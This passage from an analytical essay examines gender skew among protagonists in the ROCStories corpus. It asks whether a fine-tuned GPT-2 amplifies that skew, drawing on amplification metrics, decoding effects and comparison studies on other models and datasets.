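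The gap between ROCStories and the fairy tales is larger, but fairy tales are old and full of kings and quests, while the ROCStories workers had to write realistic stories about everyday life. The main characters of modern novels are a better comparison. Beguš cites research by Kraicer and Piper on 1,333 novels published between 2001 and 2015, in which women were underrepresented among characters overall but as common as men among protagonists. By that standard, the 42.5% in ROCStories is low for contemporary fiction.

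The fairy-tale studies also compared what female and male characters do, which nobody seems to have counted in ROCStories. In *Are Fairy Tales Fair?*, female characters were more often involved in cooking, cleaning and grooming, and male characters in success, failure and aggression. Zhou and colleagues found that events such as weeping, combing and baking were more typical of female characters, and events such as hunting, shooting and judging of male ones.

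*Are Fairy Tales Fair?* also found patterns that contradict gender stereotypes. Male characters more often helped others, and female characters were 6.8 times as likely to defy authority, often by disobeying their parents. A similar count for ROCStories could reveal such exceptions, and would show whether women do most of the cooking or Tina is unusual.

### Possible causes

Nobody appears to have tested what caused the patterns in ROCStories, so the explanations below rely on evidence from other texts or on how the stories were collected.

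Some of the differences in motives may reflect real life. If the women the workers know spend more time looking after relatives, realistic stories will link women with family. But about half of all people are women, so realism does not explain why men lead more of the stories.

Another possibility is that people who have to invent something quickly fall back on stereotypes. Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, found signs of this in a corpus of 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowdworkers had read the caption of a photo they could not see, then written a new caption that was definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. Rudinger and colleagues measured how strongly each word in the original captions was associated with each word in the new ones, using pointwise mutual information:

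PMI(w₁, w₂) = log [P(w₁, w₂) / (P(w₁) × P(w₂))]

The fraction divides how often the two words occur together by how often they would do so by chance. As an invented example, suppose "women" is in 5% of the original captions and "gossip" is in 0.1% of the new ones. By chance, both would occur in 0.005% of pairs. If they occur together in 0.02% of pairs, the fraction is 4 and the PMI is log 4, or about 1.4. A PMI of zero means no association.

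The words most strongly associated with "women" included "gossip", "husbands" and "actresses". For "men", they included "supervisors", "engineers" and "lumberjacks" in new captions that only had to be possibly true. The stereotypes seemed strongest in these captions, and Rudinger and colleagues suggest that workers rely on stereotypes more when a task gives them more freedom. ROCStories workers had even more freedom, because they could choose any topic.

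This evidence is limited because a worker who writes "hairdresser" may be responding to a caption about a woman in a salon, not to a stereotype. The workers also usually started from captions that mentioned a man or a woman, so the study does not explain why ROCStories writers chose men more often. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found that the human-written sentences in the same corpus associate men with violence, work and physical activity, through words such as "wrestling", "suits" and "poker". Because it analysed the same sentences, it adds detail but does not independently confirm the earlier findings.

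The makers did not report the workers' gender, so men may also have written most of ROCStories and preferred to write about men. But studies of other writers suggest that an author's gender may have little effect on the gender patterns in their stories. On Wattpad, male authors used 1.23 male pronouns for every female one, and female authors used 1.25. When Fast and colleagues trained a classifier to guess an author's gender from the stereotypes in a story, it was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

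Beguš found no general link between a writer's gender and the gender of the characters in the Mechanical Turk stories, although about 56% of the writers were men and 58% of the male and female characters were male. The plot may have hidden a weak link, since workers tended to follow the traditional version in which a man creates a woman, and 69% of the artificial humans were female. Still, if ROCStories writers were similar, recruiting equal numbers of women and men would not have balanced the corpus.

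A few very productive workers could also have skewed the results. The most prolific wrote about 6% of the first release. Even if this person also wrote 6% of the 7,358 test stories with a resolved gender, all of them about men, women would lead only about 45% of the rest, so one worker can't explain the whole gap between male and female leads. Several prolific workers with similar habits might, and even one could affect a less common pattern, such as the link between men and money, by writing hundreds of similar plots. Repeating the analysis with each worker's stories counted as a group would show how much this matters, if the corpus's makers still have the worker records.

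The example stories in the instructions may also have influenced these patterns. The good examples included Bill and Sam's basketball game and a corrected version of the story about Miley's cheating. The basketball-playing puppy in the bad version of Bill's story is also a "he". Workers who modeled their stories on these examples might have written more sports stories about men, which would fit the link between male protagonists and leisure. The examples are less likely to explain why men lead more stories, because one good example is about males, one is about a girl and the third is about a whole family. An experiment could test their influence by giving some workers the original examples and others the same examples with the genders swapped.

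## Whether GPT-2 trained on the corpus exceeds its gender skew

Only Huang and colleagues appear to have tested whether a model trained on ROCStories repeats or exaggerates the corpus's male majority among protagonists. Among stories with an identifiable male or female protagonist, the protagonist was male in 63.5% of those written by their fine-tuned GPT-2 and 57.5% of those written by people under the same titles. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a difference this large. But GPT-2 also wrote far more stories in the first person, which could account for some, or conceivably all, of the difference.

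### The experiment and its counts

The fine-tuned GPT-2 wrote one story for each of the 9,796 test titles. The full counts for both sets of stories are:

| | Human-written stories | GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Female protagonist | 3,127 (31.9%) | 2,078 (21.2%) |
| Male protagonist | 4,231 (43.2%) | 3,619 (36.9%) |
| Gender unresolved | 2,438 (24.9%) | 4,099 (41.8%) |
| Male share of resolved stories | 57.5% | 63.5% |

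GPT-2's stories have 1.74 male protagonists for every female one, compared with 1.35 in the human-written stories. GPT-2 wrote fewer stories with identifiably male or female protagonists than people did. The ratio rose because the number of female protagonists fell by a third, while the number of male protagonists fell by only a seventh.

### A formal measure of amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, devised a way to express such a change as a single number. They worked with programs that label photographs, including one that names the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. For an item o, such as cooking, and a gender g, their bias score is the share of o's gendered occurrences that belong to g:

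b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′), summed over every gender g′

Here c(o, g) is the number of times o and g occur together. With two genders, a score above 0.5 means o occurs more often with g than with the other gender. In their example, cooking scores 0.66 for women in the training photographs and 0.84 in the trained program's labels, so the amplification is 0.18.

For a whole set of items O, Zhao and colleagues add up the changes for all the pairs that already leaned towards a gender in the training data, and divide by the number of items:

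mean amplification = (1/|O|) × Σ [b̃(o, g) − b*(o, g)], summed over pairs with b*(o, g) > 1/|G|

The score b* comes from the training data, b̃ comes from the model's output, and |G| is the number of genders. Mean amplification across 212 activities was 0.050, though fewer than half of them showed any amplification. For activities with a training score above 0.7 for either gender, the mean was 0.072.

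For ROCStories, Huang and colleagues published the necessary counts for only one item, being the protagonist. The sum therefore has a single term:

- b*(protagonist, male) = 4,231 / (4,231 + 3,127) = 0.575
- b̃(protagonist, male) = 3,619 / (3,619 + 2,078) = 0.635
- amplification = 0.635 − 0.575 = 0.060, or six percentage points

Some studies, such as *BRIDGE the Gap*, instead measure the gap between the two groups. By that method the amplification is 12 points, because the gap between male and female protagonists grows from 15 points to 27. The same counts can therefore give an amplification of six points in one study and 12 in another.

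A rough significance test treats every story as an independent draw. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.635 × 0.365 / 5,697 + 0.575 × 0.425 / 7,358) ≈ 0.0086

and the rise of 0.060 is about seven times as large. The stories are not really independent, because some workers wrote hundreds or thousands of them. But the true variance would have to be about 12 times the calculated one to bring the rise down to two standard errors, the usual threshold for significance. Dependence between stories is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

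Amplification also means something different here than in the photograph study. A photograph of a man cooking has a correct label, so a program that labels him as a woman has made a mistake. But a title such as "The Test" can have a protagonist of any gender, so none of GPT-2's male leads is an error, and the skew exists only in the collection as a whole.

Strictly, b* should come from the stories the model was trained on, but the calculation above uses human-written stories for the test titles. Zhao and colleagues assume that the training and evaluation sets have the same distribution, and using the same titles for people and GPT-2 removes one obvious way the two sets could differ.

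*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) points out that the measure applies only to individual words and would need to be extended to serve as a general one. The figure of 0.060 therefore measures only the gender of the protagonists, not how the stories portray them. Researchers could also apply the formula to verbs, comparing the male share of protagonists who cook, drive or cry in the two sets of stories. Nobody appears to have published such counts for ROCStories.

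### The first-person stories

GPT-2 produced 1,661 more unresolved stories than the human writers did. Most unresolved stories are told in the first person, but story length may also contribute a little. GPT-2's stories averaged about 37 tokens, compared with 44 for the human-written ones, so they had less room for a *he* or *she* that would reveal gender.

The increase matters because nobody knows who would have led these stories if GPT-2 had written them in the third person. Suppose it had done so for 1,661 of them, which would make the number of resolved stories equal in both sets. The male share would then depend on how many of the 1,661 had female leads:

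| Female share of the 1,661 stories | Resulting male share for GPT-2 | Rise over human stories (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.1% | 8.6 |
| 36.5%, as in GPT-2's resolved stories | 63.5% | 6.0 |
| 42.5%, as in the human resolved stories | 62.2% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 60.5% | 3.0 |
| 63.2% | 57.5% | 0 |

The rise disappears if about 63% of the missing stories would have had female leads. This figure is a sensitivity bound, not an estimate of the actual share. The actual share could also be below 36.5%, in which case the published counts understate the amplification.

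A figure of 63% would be surprising, since women lead only 42.5% of the resolved human stories. GPT-2 would need to have turned about 34% of potential female leads into an unresolved narrator but only 14% of potential male leads. This could conceivably happen if titles about family or feelings usually lead people to write about women and GPT-2 to write "I". But there is no evidence of an effect this strong, so some amplification probably remains, though its size is much less certain than the seven standard errors suggest.

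In image generators, apparent bias amplification can shrink a lot once the comparison is fair. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the share of women in Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with the share in captioned images from its training data. At first, the generated pictures appeared more skewed by an average of 12.57 points.

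However, about 60% of the training captions mentioned gender, while the prompts did not. Captions often mentioned it when the person's gender was less common in the occupation. For mechanics, 68% of the images of women had a caption with a gender word, compared with 30% of the images of men. Including captions with gender words therefore made the training data look more balanced than the data that resembled the prompts. When Seshadri and colleagues used only captions without gender words that were worded similarly to the prompts, the amplification fell to 4.35 points.

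In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the human-written and GPT-2 stories with a resolved gender no longer match title by title. Restoring the match would help settle the question. For the titles on which GPT-2 wrote in the first person, a researcher could check the lead character's gender in the human-written stories. If women lead about 42% of those with a resolved gender, the choice of titles is unlikely to explain the rise. If women lead more than 60%, the rise is doubtful. A researcher could also generate many stories for every title and compare only the third-person ones, giving each title equal weight.

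The right figure also depends on the question. Readers of GPT-2's stories encounter 1.74 identifiable men for every identifiable woman, whatever the reason, and the gender a first-person narrator might have doesn't change that. The narrator's gender matters only for the claim that GPT-2 learned a stronger preference for male characters than its training stories show.

### Portrayal in the GPT-2 stories

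GPT-2's stories portray female and male protagonists differently in mostly the same ways as the human-written stories. Based on COMeT's inferences, male protagonists again scored higher on intellect and female protagonists higher on appearance. Huang and colleagues report that the appearance gap was wider in GPT-2's stories, which is their clearest evidence that the model also exaggerates differences in portrayal. They do not claim that the intellect gap widened.

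The paper gives neither the size of the increase nor a significance test, and its use of z-scores could affect the result. If the team standardised the human and GPT-2 scores separately, the gap could widen simply because GPT-2's stories are more alike, which would make their standard deviation smaller. Standardising all the scores together would rule out this explanation. The paper mentions a transformation of "all" scores, which suggests, but does not quite establish, that the team standardised them together.

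The inferred motives may also show amplification. Anxiety, death and risk were not significantly linked with gender in the human-written stories but were in GPT-2's. Death and risk were associated with male protagonists, while the paper's text does not state the direction for anxiety. A larger sample cannot explain the new links, because fewer GPT-2 stories (5,697) than human ones (7,358) had a resolved gender.

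A link that is significant in one set of stories but not the other may still be similarly strong in both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the association between risk and male protagonists is 0.05 in the human stories and 0.07 in GPT-2's, and that any value above 0.06 is significant. Only GPT-2's association would be significant, but the difference of 0.02 may well be due to chance. The researchers do not report a test of the difference itself, which they would need to show amplification. They could, for instance, analyse both sets together and check whether the link between gender and risk depends on whether a human or GPT-2 wrote the story.

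The results for feelings followed the human-written stories. Female and male protagonists did not differ overall, and differences appeared only in reactions between characters.

The paper's conclusion loosely describes female protagonists as "more positive" when they interact with others, but the measure covers the other characters' feelings. In the spaghetti story, for example, it would record that Tina's boyfriend is grateful, whatever Tina herself feels. The finding is therefore closer to a stereotype of women as pleasing others than to one of women as cheerful.

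### Guessing gender from the inferences

A fine-tuned version of the language model BERT predicted the gender of protagonists in GPT-2's stories from COMeT's inferences with 68.15% accuracy.

How good this result is depends on the mix of genders in the test set, which the paper does not report. If half the protagonists were male, the classifier made 36% fewer mistakes than guessing would. If the mix was the same as in all of GPT-2's resolved stories, it made only 13% fewer mistakes than always answering "male" would.

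The paper does not give the size of the test set either. If it contained a tenth of the resolved stories, or about 570, the standard error of the accuracy would be roughly two percentage points. The advantage over always answering "male" would then be a little more than two standard errors, enough to suggest a real signal but not a strong one. Reporting accuracy separately for female and male protagonists would make the result much easier to interpret, since always answering "male" scores 100% for men and 0% for women.

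Huang and colleagues do not report how accurately a classifier can predict gender from the human-written stories, so even very high accuracy on GPT-2's stories would not show amplification. If accuracy were equally high on the human-written stories, GPT-2 would only have repeated the differences in its training data.

### What the experiment leaves out

The experiment compares people with one fine-tuned model, so it cannot show where any additional skew came from. GPT-2 had learned from a large collection of web pages before it was fine-tuned on ROCStories. Stańczak and Augenstein cite research that examined training corpora of popular language-processing methods and found more male than female pronouns in every one. The extra male protagonists may therefore reflect what GPT-2 learned in pretraining.

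Testing GPT-2 without fine-tuning would help to separate the influence of pretraining from that of ROCStories. This model has not learned to write five-sentence stories from titles, but researchers could include a few examples in the prompt. If, hypothetically, 70% of its stories had male leads, fine-tuning on ROCStories would have reduced the share to 63.5%. If only 55% did, fine-tuning would have increased the skew. A model trained on ROCStories alone, without pretraining, would provide a further comparison.

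Huang and colleagues also appear to have trained the model only once. The calculation of seven standard errors accounts for chance in drawing stories from that model, but not for variation between models that start from different random settings or stop training at different points. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) found in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* that amplification in classifiers can change greatly during training and is related to the model's capacity and the amount of training data. They did not study story generators, but their results are a good reason to repeat the experiment with several training runs and more than one size of GPT-2.

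All the stories were also generated with the same decoding settings, and the model might produce a male share of 60% or 66% at another temperature.

There is also no comparison with the training stories. This probably matters little for the overall male share if the test titles are a random sample of the corpus, but it matters more for the plots. If GPT-2 links male protagonists with risk, researchers could use the training stories to see whether it copied the link from a few memorable plots or strengthened a weak tendency. They could also check whether some of GPT-2's stories closely copy training stories.

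The comparison also depends on how accurately the program identifies the protagonist. If it misses a larger share of female leads in GPT-2's stories than in human ones, it could make GPT-2 appear to amplify the corpus's skew when it does not. Human readers could check for this by recording the protagonist's gender in a few hundred stories from each set.

### Replications and later generators

No one appears to have repeated the experiment on ROCStories. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites the original experiment as finding that the model's protagonists were more often male. That finding alone does not show that the model amplified the skew, because the human-written stories also have more male protagonists.

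Two later papers by overlapping groups of researchers warn about the problem without measuring it. *Affective and Dynamic Beam Search for Story Generation* (Huang, Qasemi and colleagues, 2023) presents AffGen, a generator that adds a surprising twist to a story, and warns that models trained on ROCStories "can replicate and amplify these biases". *Returning to the Start* (Brei, Zhao and Chaturvedi, 2024) describes RENarGen, one version of which uses GPT-2 models fine-tuned on the corpus to write a story's last sentence before its middle. It says more cautiously that the system "might replicate or amplify this bias".

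Snigdha Chaturvedi co-wrote both papers and the 2021 study, so the papers' warnings are not independent support for the study. Neither paper reports a gender test. Both teams had people judge the stories for qualities such as coherence, but not for how they portrayed women and men. Stańczak and Augenstein reviewed 304 papers on gender bias and concluded that researchers do not test most new language-processing algorithms for bias.

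Both generators would still be convenient for a replication, because their makers have published the code and compared each system with an ordinary GPT-2 fine-tuned on ROCStories. The generators start from a story's first sentence, which often names the main character, so they are better suited to testing how characters are portrayed than to counting female and male leads. One of AffGen's examples begins with Grayson, who wants to bake his brother a birthday cake. A researcher could replace "Grayson" with a woman's name and "his" with "her", generate many stories from each version, and compare what happens to the two characters.

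AffGen chooses its twists partly by their valence and arousal scores in the NRC lexicon, which Huang and colleagues used in 2021 to measure characters' feelings. A test of AffGen should use another measure of emotion, or it would partly measure the program's own selection rule.

The closest replication of the method used Reddit stories and GPT-3.5 rather than ROCStories and GPT-2. Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz had GPT-3.5 write 206,226 stories from the same prompts as the Reddit stories. In GPT-3.5's stories, female protagonists scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than male ones on appearance, compared with 0.14 in the human stories, and 0.07 lower on intellect, compared with 0.04. The gaps were also wider in GPT-3.5's stories for the other four qualities measured, although the researchers describe the human and machine biases as similar.

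The wider gap between GPT-3.5's female and male characters agrees with the wider appearance gap in GPT-2's stories, but it is weaker evidence about training. The team did not fine-tune GPT-3.5 on the Reddit stories, so the gap does not show that the model exaggerated a skew in its training data. GPT-3.5 also wrote mostly in the third person, even when the prompt was in the first, whereas the fine-tuned GPT-2 used the first person more than people did. A replication on ROCStories should therefore report the share of first-person stories alongside the count of men and women.

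## Why a trained generator can exaggerate a skew in its data

A model that matched its training stories would write about women and men in the same proportions as the crowdworkers did. The fine-tuned GPT-2 of Huang and colleagues raised the male share of protagonists from 57.5% to 63.5%. The extra skew could have come from pretraining on web text, from fine-tuning on ROCStories or from decoding. A skew can also grow when a new model is trained on an older model's stories. Nobody appears to have separated these causes for ROCStories, so most of the evidence below comes from chatbots, classifiers and image programs.

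### Associations left over from pretraining

ROCStories is small for a training set, with 98,161 stories of about 44 tokens each, or roughly 4.3 million tokens in total. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights learned in pretraining, so an association learned from the web can survive if the stories rarely contradict it. If the web pages used to pretrain GPT-2 favoured men more strongly than ROCStories does, the remaining preference could push the male share above 57.5%.

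Studies disagree about how much of a pretrained model's bias survives fine-tuning. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether such biases carry over into the fine-tuned model. They used RoBERTa, a language model that researchers usually fine-tune to classify text rather than generate it. For one task, they trained it on more than 400,000 online biographies to identify which of 28 occupations a person had, with the pronouns removed. The classifier recognised surgeons more often when the original biography used "he" than when it used "she".

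Before fine-tuning, the team then added random noise to the pretrained model, removed its gender associations with a published method, or skipped pretraining altogether. The differences between "he" and "she" biographies barely changed. Even without pretraining, the differences across occupations correlated at 0.93 with the ordinary model's. The share of "she" biographies in the fine-tuning data predicted the differences much better than the pretrained model's biases did. If story generators behave the same way, most of GPT-2's skew should come from ROCStories.

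When Steed and colleagues balanced the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, the pretrained classifier still showed almost the same gender differences. A second task, flagging toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, suggests why. The team deleted every comment that mentioned certain groups from the fine-tuning data. The pretrained classifier's biases stayed much the same, while the biases of a classifier without pretraining no longer resembled the original pattern. Pretraining can therefore supply an association that the fine-tuning data lacks. The team warns that the results may not apply beyond classification, so they may not hold for story generators.

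*Bias after Prompting* (2025), by researchers at Apple, found a stronger link in models adapted by prompting. For gender, a model's biases before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94 in a coreference task. This is less surprising than it would be for fine-tuning, because prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. A high correlation also means only that the same pattern persists, though it could be weaker or stronger than before.

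### The OLMo comparison

To find out whether pretraining amplifies a skew, researchers need the pretraining text, which many developers keep private. The makers of OLMo, a language model with seven billion parameters, published their pretraining corpus, Dolma. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used it in *How Far Can Bias Go?* to compare the skew in the model with the skew in its data for 220 occupations.

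For each occupation, the team sampled 100,000 Dolma documents and counted gendered words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The team then gave the model 23 prompts per occupation, such as the unfinished sentence "On a typical day, the engineer", and generated 50 responses to each prompt under each of four decoding settings. They classified a response as female if its gendered words were all female and as male if they were all male, and discarded the rest.

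They tested the base model, which had only pretraining, and two versions with further training. The makers fine-tuned the SFT version on example instructions with good answers. The Instruct version had additional training on pairs of answers, which made the preferred answer in each pair more probable.

| | Change in women's average share from Dolma (points) | Average distance from an even split (points) |
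|---|---|---|
| Dolma | | 25 |
| OLMo base | −8.5 | 35 |
| OLMo SFT | +10.5 | 21 |
| OLMo Instruct | +27.1 | 25 |

The base model reduced women's share in 21 of 22 occupational sectors, with cleaning the exception. Pretraining can therefore leave a model more skewed than the web text it was trained on. If the same happened to GPT-2, it already overrepresented men before it was trained on ROCStories.

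Later training can reverse the direction of the skew, as it did in the tuned versions. This happened even though 61% of the gendered associations in the SFT examples were male. In the preference data, the preferred answers were less male-skewed than the rejected ones, which may have pushed Instruct towards women. Instruct ended up as far from an even split as Dolma, but mostly in favour of women. Both versions still gave women a lower share in manual trades than in most other work, so some of the stereotype remained.

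Two features of the study make the exact changes uncertain. The base model completed sentences, while the tuned models answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is an engineer", so part of the difference between them may come from the prompts. The team also counted individual words in Dolma but whole responses in the models' output. Discarding responses that mention both genders removes the most balanced ones, which could make the base model look more skewed than it is.

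### Frequent patterns and rare ones

Fine-tuning does not automatically favour the majority. Suppose that a model has to learn only one thing, the probability q that a protagonist is male, from stories of which 57.5% have a male protagonist. Making the training stories as probable as possible means minimising the average loss:

L(q) = −0.575 × log q − 0.425 × log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.575/q = 0.425/(1 − q), so q = 0.575. A model with enough data and training would therefore reproduce the skew exactly.

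A generator can exaggerate a skew when the less common pattern is too rare to learn well. If the corpus has 200 stories about men repairing cars and eight about women doing so, the model has little evidence about how the eight usually go and may fall back on the common version. This would affect what women and men do in the stories more than how many of each there are, because the model sees thousands of examples of the overall balance. It could help explain why GPT-2's stories linked men with risk and death when the human-written ones did not.

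An experiment on privacy offers some support. Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024), in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a small relative of GPT-2, on Wikipedia articles. They did this once in the ordinary way and several times with differential privacy, a method that limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example. Every example produces a gradient, the adjustment that would make the model predict that example better. Private training shrinks any gradient g that is larger than a limit C:

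g → g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

Private training shrinks any example's gradient that is larger than a limit, C, down to that limit, then adds random noise. In the experiment C was 0.1, so a gradient of size 0.2 would lose half its size and one of size 0.4 would lose three quarters. Unfamiliar examples tend to have larger gradients, so they lose a larger share. In the experiment, text with many female words had larger gradients than text with many male words, and private training widened the gap.

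The team compared how toxic the models' sentences were after prompts such as "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". In the table, ε is the privacy setting, and a smaller value means stronger privacy.

| DistilGPT2 | Toxicity, male prompts | Toxicity, female prompts | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.074 | 0.092 | 0.018 | 1.24 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.016 | 1.85 |
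| Private, ε = 3 | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.052 | 1.76 |
| Private, ε = 10 | 0.052 | 0.131 | 0.079 | 2.51 |
| Private, ε = 20 | 0.081 | 0.167 | 0.087 | 2.08 |

Private fine-tuning increased the difference in toxicity between female and male prompts at every setting, and the team found increases on its other gender measures too. Ordinary fine-tuning cut toxicity by 74% for male prompts and 62% for female ones. This slightly reduced the difference but raised the ratio of female to male toxicity, so ordinary fine-tuning amplified the bias by one measure but not the other.

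Weaker learning of rare patterns does not fully explain these results. If it did, the strongest privacy setting should have produced the largest gap, but in this table it produced the smallest of the three. Srivastava and colleagues report a general trend in the expected direction across their measures and attribute the irregularities to randomness in training. Huang and colleagues do not report using private training, so the private-training experiment shows only that a training method can widen a gap by disturbing how a model learns.

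### A dialogue model that amplified its data

The closest parallel to GPT-2 and ROCStories is an older experiment on dialogue. *Queens are Powerful too* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2019) studied LIGHT, a collection of conversations between pairs of crowdworkers playing characters in a fantasy world. Of the gendered words in LIGHT's training set, such as "king" and "queen", 73.4% were male. The team pretrained a model on about 2.2 billion examples from Reddit, fine-tuned it on LIGHT and had it reply in test conversations. They then grouped the model's replies by the gendered words in the human reply at the same point.

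| Gendered words in the human reply | Share of test set | Male share of the model's gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 88.4% |
| Male only | 27.2% | 90.3% |
| Female only | 7.6% | 78.0% |
| Both | 4.6% | 80.1% |

If replies are about equally long in each row, weighting the rows by their size and by how often the model used gendered words gives an overall male share of about 88%. The same calculation for the human replies gives 73.5%, nearly the same as the training set. Fine-tuning and decoding together produced a male share about 14 points higher than that of the people the model learned from. The measure counts words rather than protagonists, so each repetition of "king" in a reply adds to the male count.

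The paper's results also help separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. By the same calculation, about 74% of the gendered words from "Reddit Base", apparently the same model before fine-tuning on LIGHT, were male. The Reddit data was 69.8% male. Both training sources were well below the final model's 88%, so it can't simply have blended the two. Another version, fine-tuned on an almost balanced set of conversations called ConvAI2, still reached about 71% in the LIGHT conversations. Either the Reddit skew survived, or the fantasy conversations led to talk of kings and knights.

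Dinan and colleagues suggest that generators default to generic text, which in LIGHT means male characters. Among the 20 most common words in the model's replies, excluding words such as "the", the only gendered nouns were "king" and "knight". One reply introduced the speaker as Abigail, the king of the kingdom. But the team generated the replies with beam search, which looks for a highly probable reply instead of drawing words at random, so the decoding method could have produced much of the exaggeration.

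### How decoding sharpens a preference

Suppose that a fine-tuned model has learned the male share perfectly, and that each story begins with a single choice between a male and a female protagonist. If p is the probability of a male one, temperature T changes it to:

p(T) = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

At a temperature of 1, p stays the same. At 0.7, the setting that Huang and colleagues used, a probability of 57.5% becomes

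0.575^1.429 / (0.575^1.429 + 0.425^1.429) ≈ 0.454 / (0.454 + 0.295) ≈ 0.606

or 60.6%. This is about half of the observed rise to 63.5%. To produce the full rise by itself in this simple model, the temperature would have to be about 0.55. As it approaches zero, the program always picks the more probable option and every protagonist is male.

Real stories rarely contain a direct choice between genders. The model picks a first name or a word such as "I", and the protagonist's gender follows from that. Temperature acts on each name, so its effect on the gender balance depends on how many names share each gender's probability. In the invented examples below, male names always have a total probability of 57.5%, all names of the same gender are equally likely, and each name is one token.

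| Male names | Female names | Male share at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 60.6% |
| 10 | 20 | 67.5% |
| 20 | 10 | 53.4% |

In the second row, 20 female names share 42.5%, so each is less probable than a male name and temperature reduces it more. In the third row, each male name is the less probable one, so the male majority shrinks. About a third more female names than male ones would be enough to produce the full rise to 63.5%. Nobody appears to have published the name frequencies in ROCStories, so it is unclear which row is closest to the actual corpus.

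Top-k sampling can have a similar effect. Suppose k is 40 and the program is choosing between 20 male names that evenly split 57.5% of the probability and 40 female names that evenly split the other 42.5%. It would keep all the male names but only half of the female ones, which would raise the male share to 73% before any effect from temperature.

The overall effect also depends on how the skew varies between titles. Suppose that half of all titles lead to a male protagonist 95% of the time and the other half only 20% of the time. The average is again 57.5%. At a temperature of 0.7, these rates become about 98.5% and 12%, and the average falls to 55%. The skew for each title has grown, but the collection as a whole is more balanced. Counting male and female protagonists separately for each title would reveal this exaggeration, but an overall count would miss it.

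Decoding may also explain why GPT-2 wrote so many stories in the first person. "I" is a single word, while the alternatives include many names. In another invented example, if "I" has a probability of 25% and 25 names have 3% each, a temperature of 0.7 raises "I" to 45%. This rise resembles the increase in gender-unresolved stories from 25% to 42%. Lowering the temperature could therefore change both the male share and the number of stories in which gender can be identified.

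Evidence from actual models is mixed. Thaler and colleagues tried OLMo with plain sampling, top-k sampling at 40, a temperature of 0.7, and top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable words up to a set total probability. For each model, differences in decoding and prompt type together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share, but the effects were statistically significant. A small percentage also does not rule out a shift of the size in question. If women's share varied between occupations with a standard deviation of 20 points, a three-point difference between two equally common settings would explain only about 0.6% of the variation.

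Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* that changing top-p, top-k or temperature significantly altered how fairly models treated different groups. Settings that produced more varied text also produced more negative text. A higher temperature might therefore bring the male share closer to that of the corpus while making some portrayals more negative, so a study should measure both.

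### Training on a model's own output

Repeated sharpening exaggerates the skew further. Suppose someone generates stories at a temperature of 0.7, trains the next model only on those stories, and repeats the process. In the simple two-way choice, the male share rises from 57.5% to 60.6%, 65%, 71%, 78% and, after five rounds, 86%. At a temperature of 1, the share would stay at 57.5% if each model learned perfectly.

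Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a more realistic version in which people keep adding new material. If each round adds m examples from people and k from the latest model, they proved that the total amplification is at most

δ × (m + k)/m

where δ is the largest average difference between a model's bias and that of its training data. The proof assumes that δ does not grow as the dataset does. If δ were six points for a story generator, the limit would be 12 points with half of the new stories from people and 30 points with a fifth from people. These are upper limits, and the actual increase could be much smaller.

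In their main gender experiment, Taori and Hashimoto trained a model to label the activity and people in photographs. They looked at activities for which 60% to 80% of the people in the data were female. The average was about 70%, but the first trained model labelled 90% as female. After 16 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the figure was 97%. It was 95% when people supplied half of the new labels. Most of the increase therefore happened in the first model, before any feedback. Activities that leaned male became more male at the same time, much like the titles in the example above.

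Another test, which measured toxicity and repetition rather than gender, used GPT-2 to complete sentences from the web. Over 13 rounds, the number of quotation marks per text, a simple sign of repetition, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with top-p sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam search increase went beyond the theoretical limit. The researchers think that choosing the most probable text made the loop less stable. This supports the suspicion that beam search contributed to the male excess in the dialogue experiment.

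Feedback can hardly explain the result on ROCStories, because people wrote the corpus and Huang and colleagues did not train GPT-2 on its own stories. It matters more for later systems. For example, a team that adds generated stories to ROCStories could pass on an exaggerated skew along with the original one.

### Cases without amplification

Models do not always exaggerate what is in their data. In the sentence-completion test, 23% of the original texts were toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's completions. OLMo's tuned versions moved towards women even though the text they were trained on leaned male. For images, Zhao and colleagues found amplification in fewer than half of the activities they studied.

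Sometimes the apparent amplification comes mainly from a mismatch between the training data and the prompts, as Seshadri and colleagues found for Stable Diffusion. Removing training captions with gender words reduced it from 12.57 points to 8.66, and separately, choosing captions worded like the prompts reduced it to 6.76.

Part of the mismatch was a difference in meaning. Captions with the word "president" included presidents of companies and local associations, while the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" mostly produced heads of state. Small changes in a prompt's wording also affected gender, with "A portrait photo of an attorney" usually producing a man and "A photo of an attorney at work" usually producing a woman.

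Using the training captions themselves as prompts reduced amplification to 0.68 points. That figure understates amplification because many captions state the person's gender, and the model nearly always followed them. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. Both figures were significantly above zero, so the mismatch explains most but not all of the original excess.

Huang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing human and GPT-2 stories with the same titles, although the first-person stories reintroduce some of the mismatch. Their result is therefore less vulnerable to this problem than the first comparison for Stable Diffusion.

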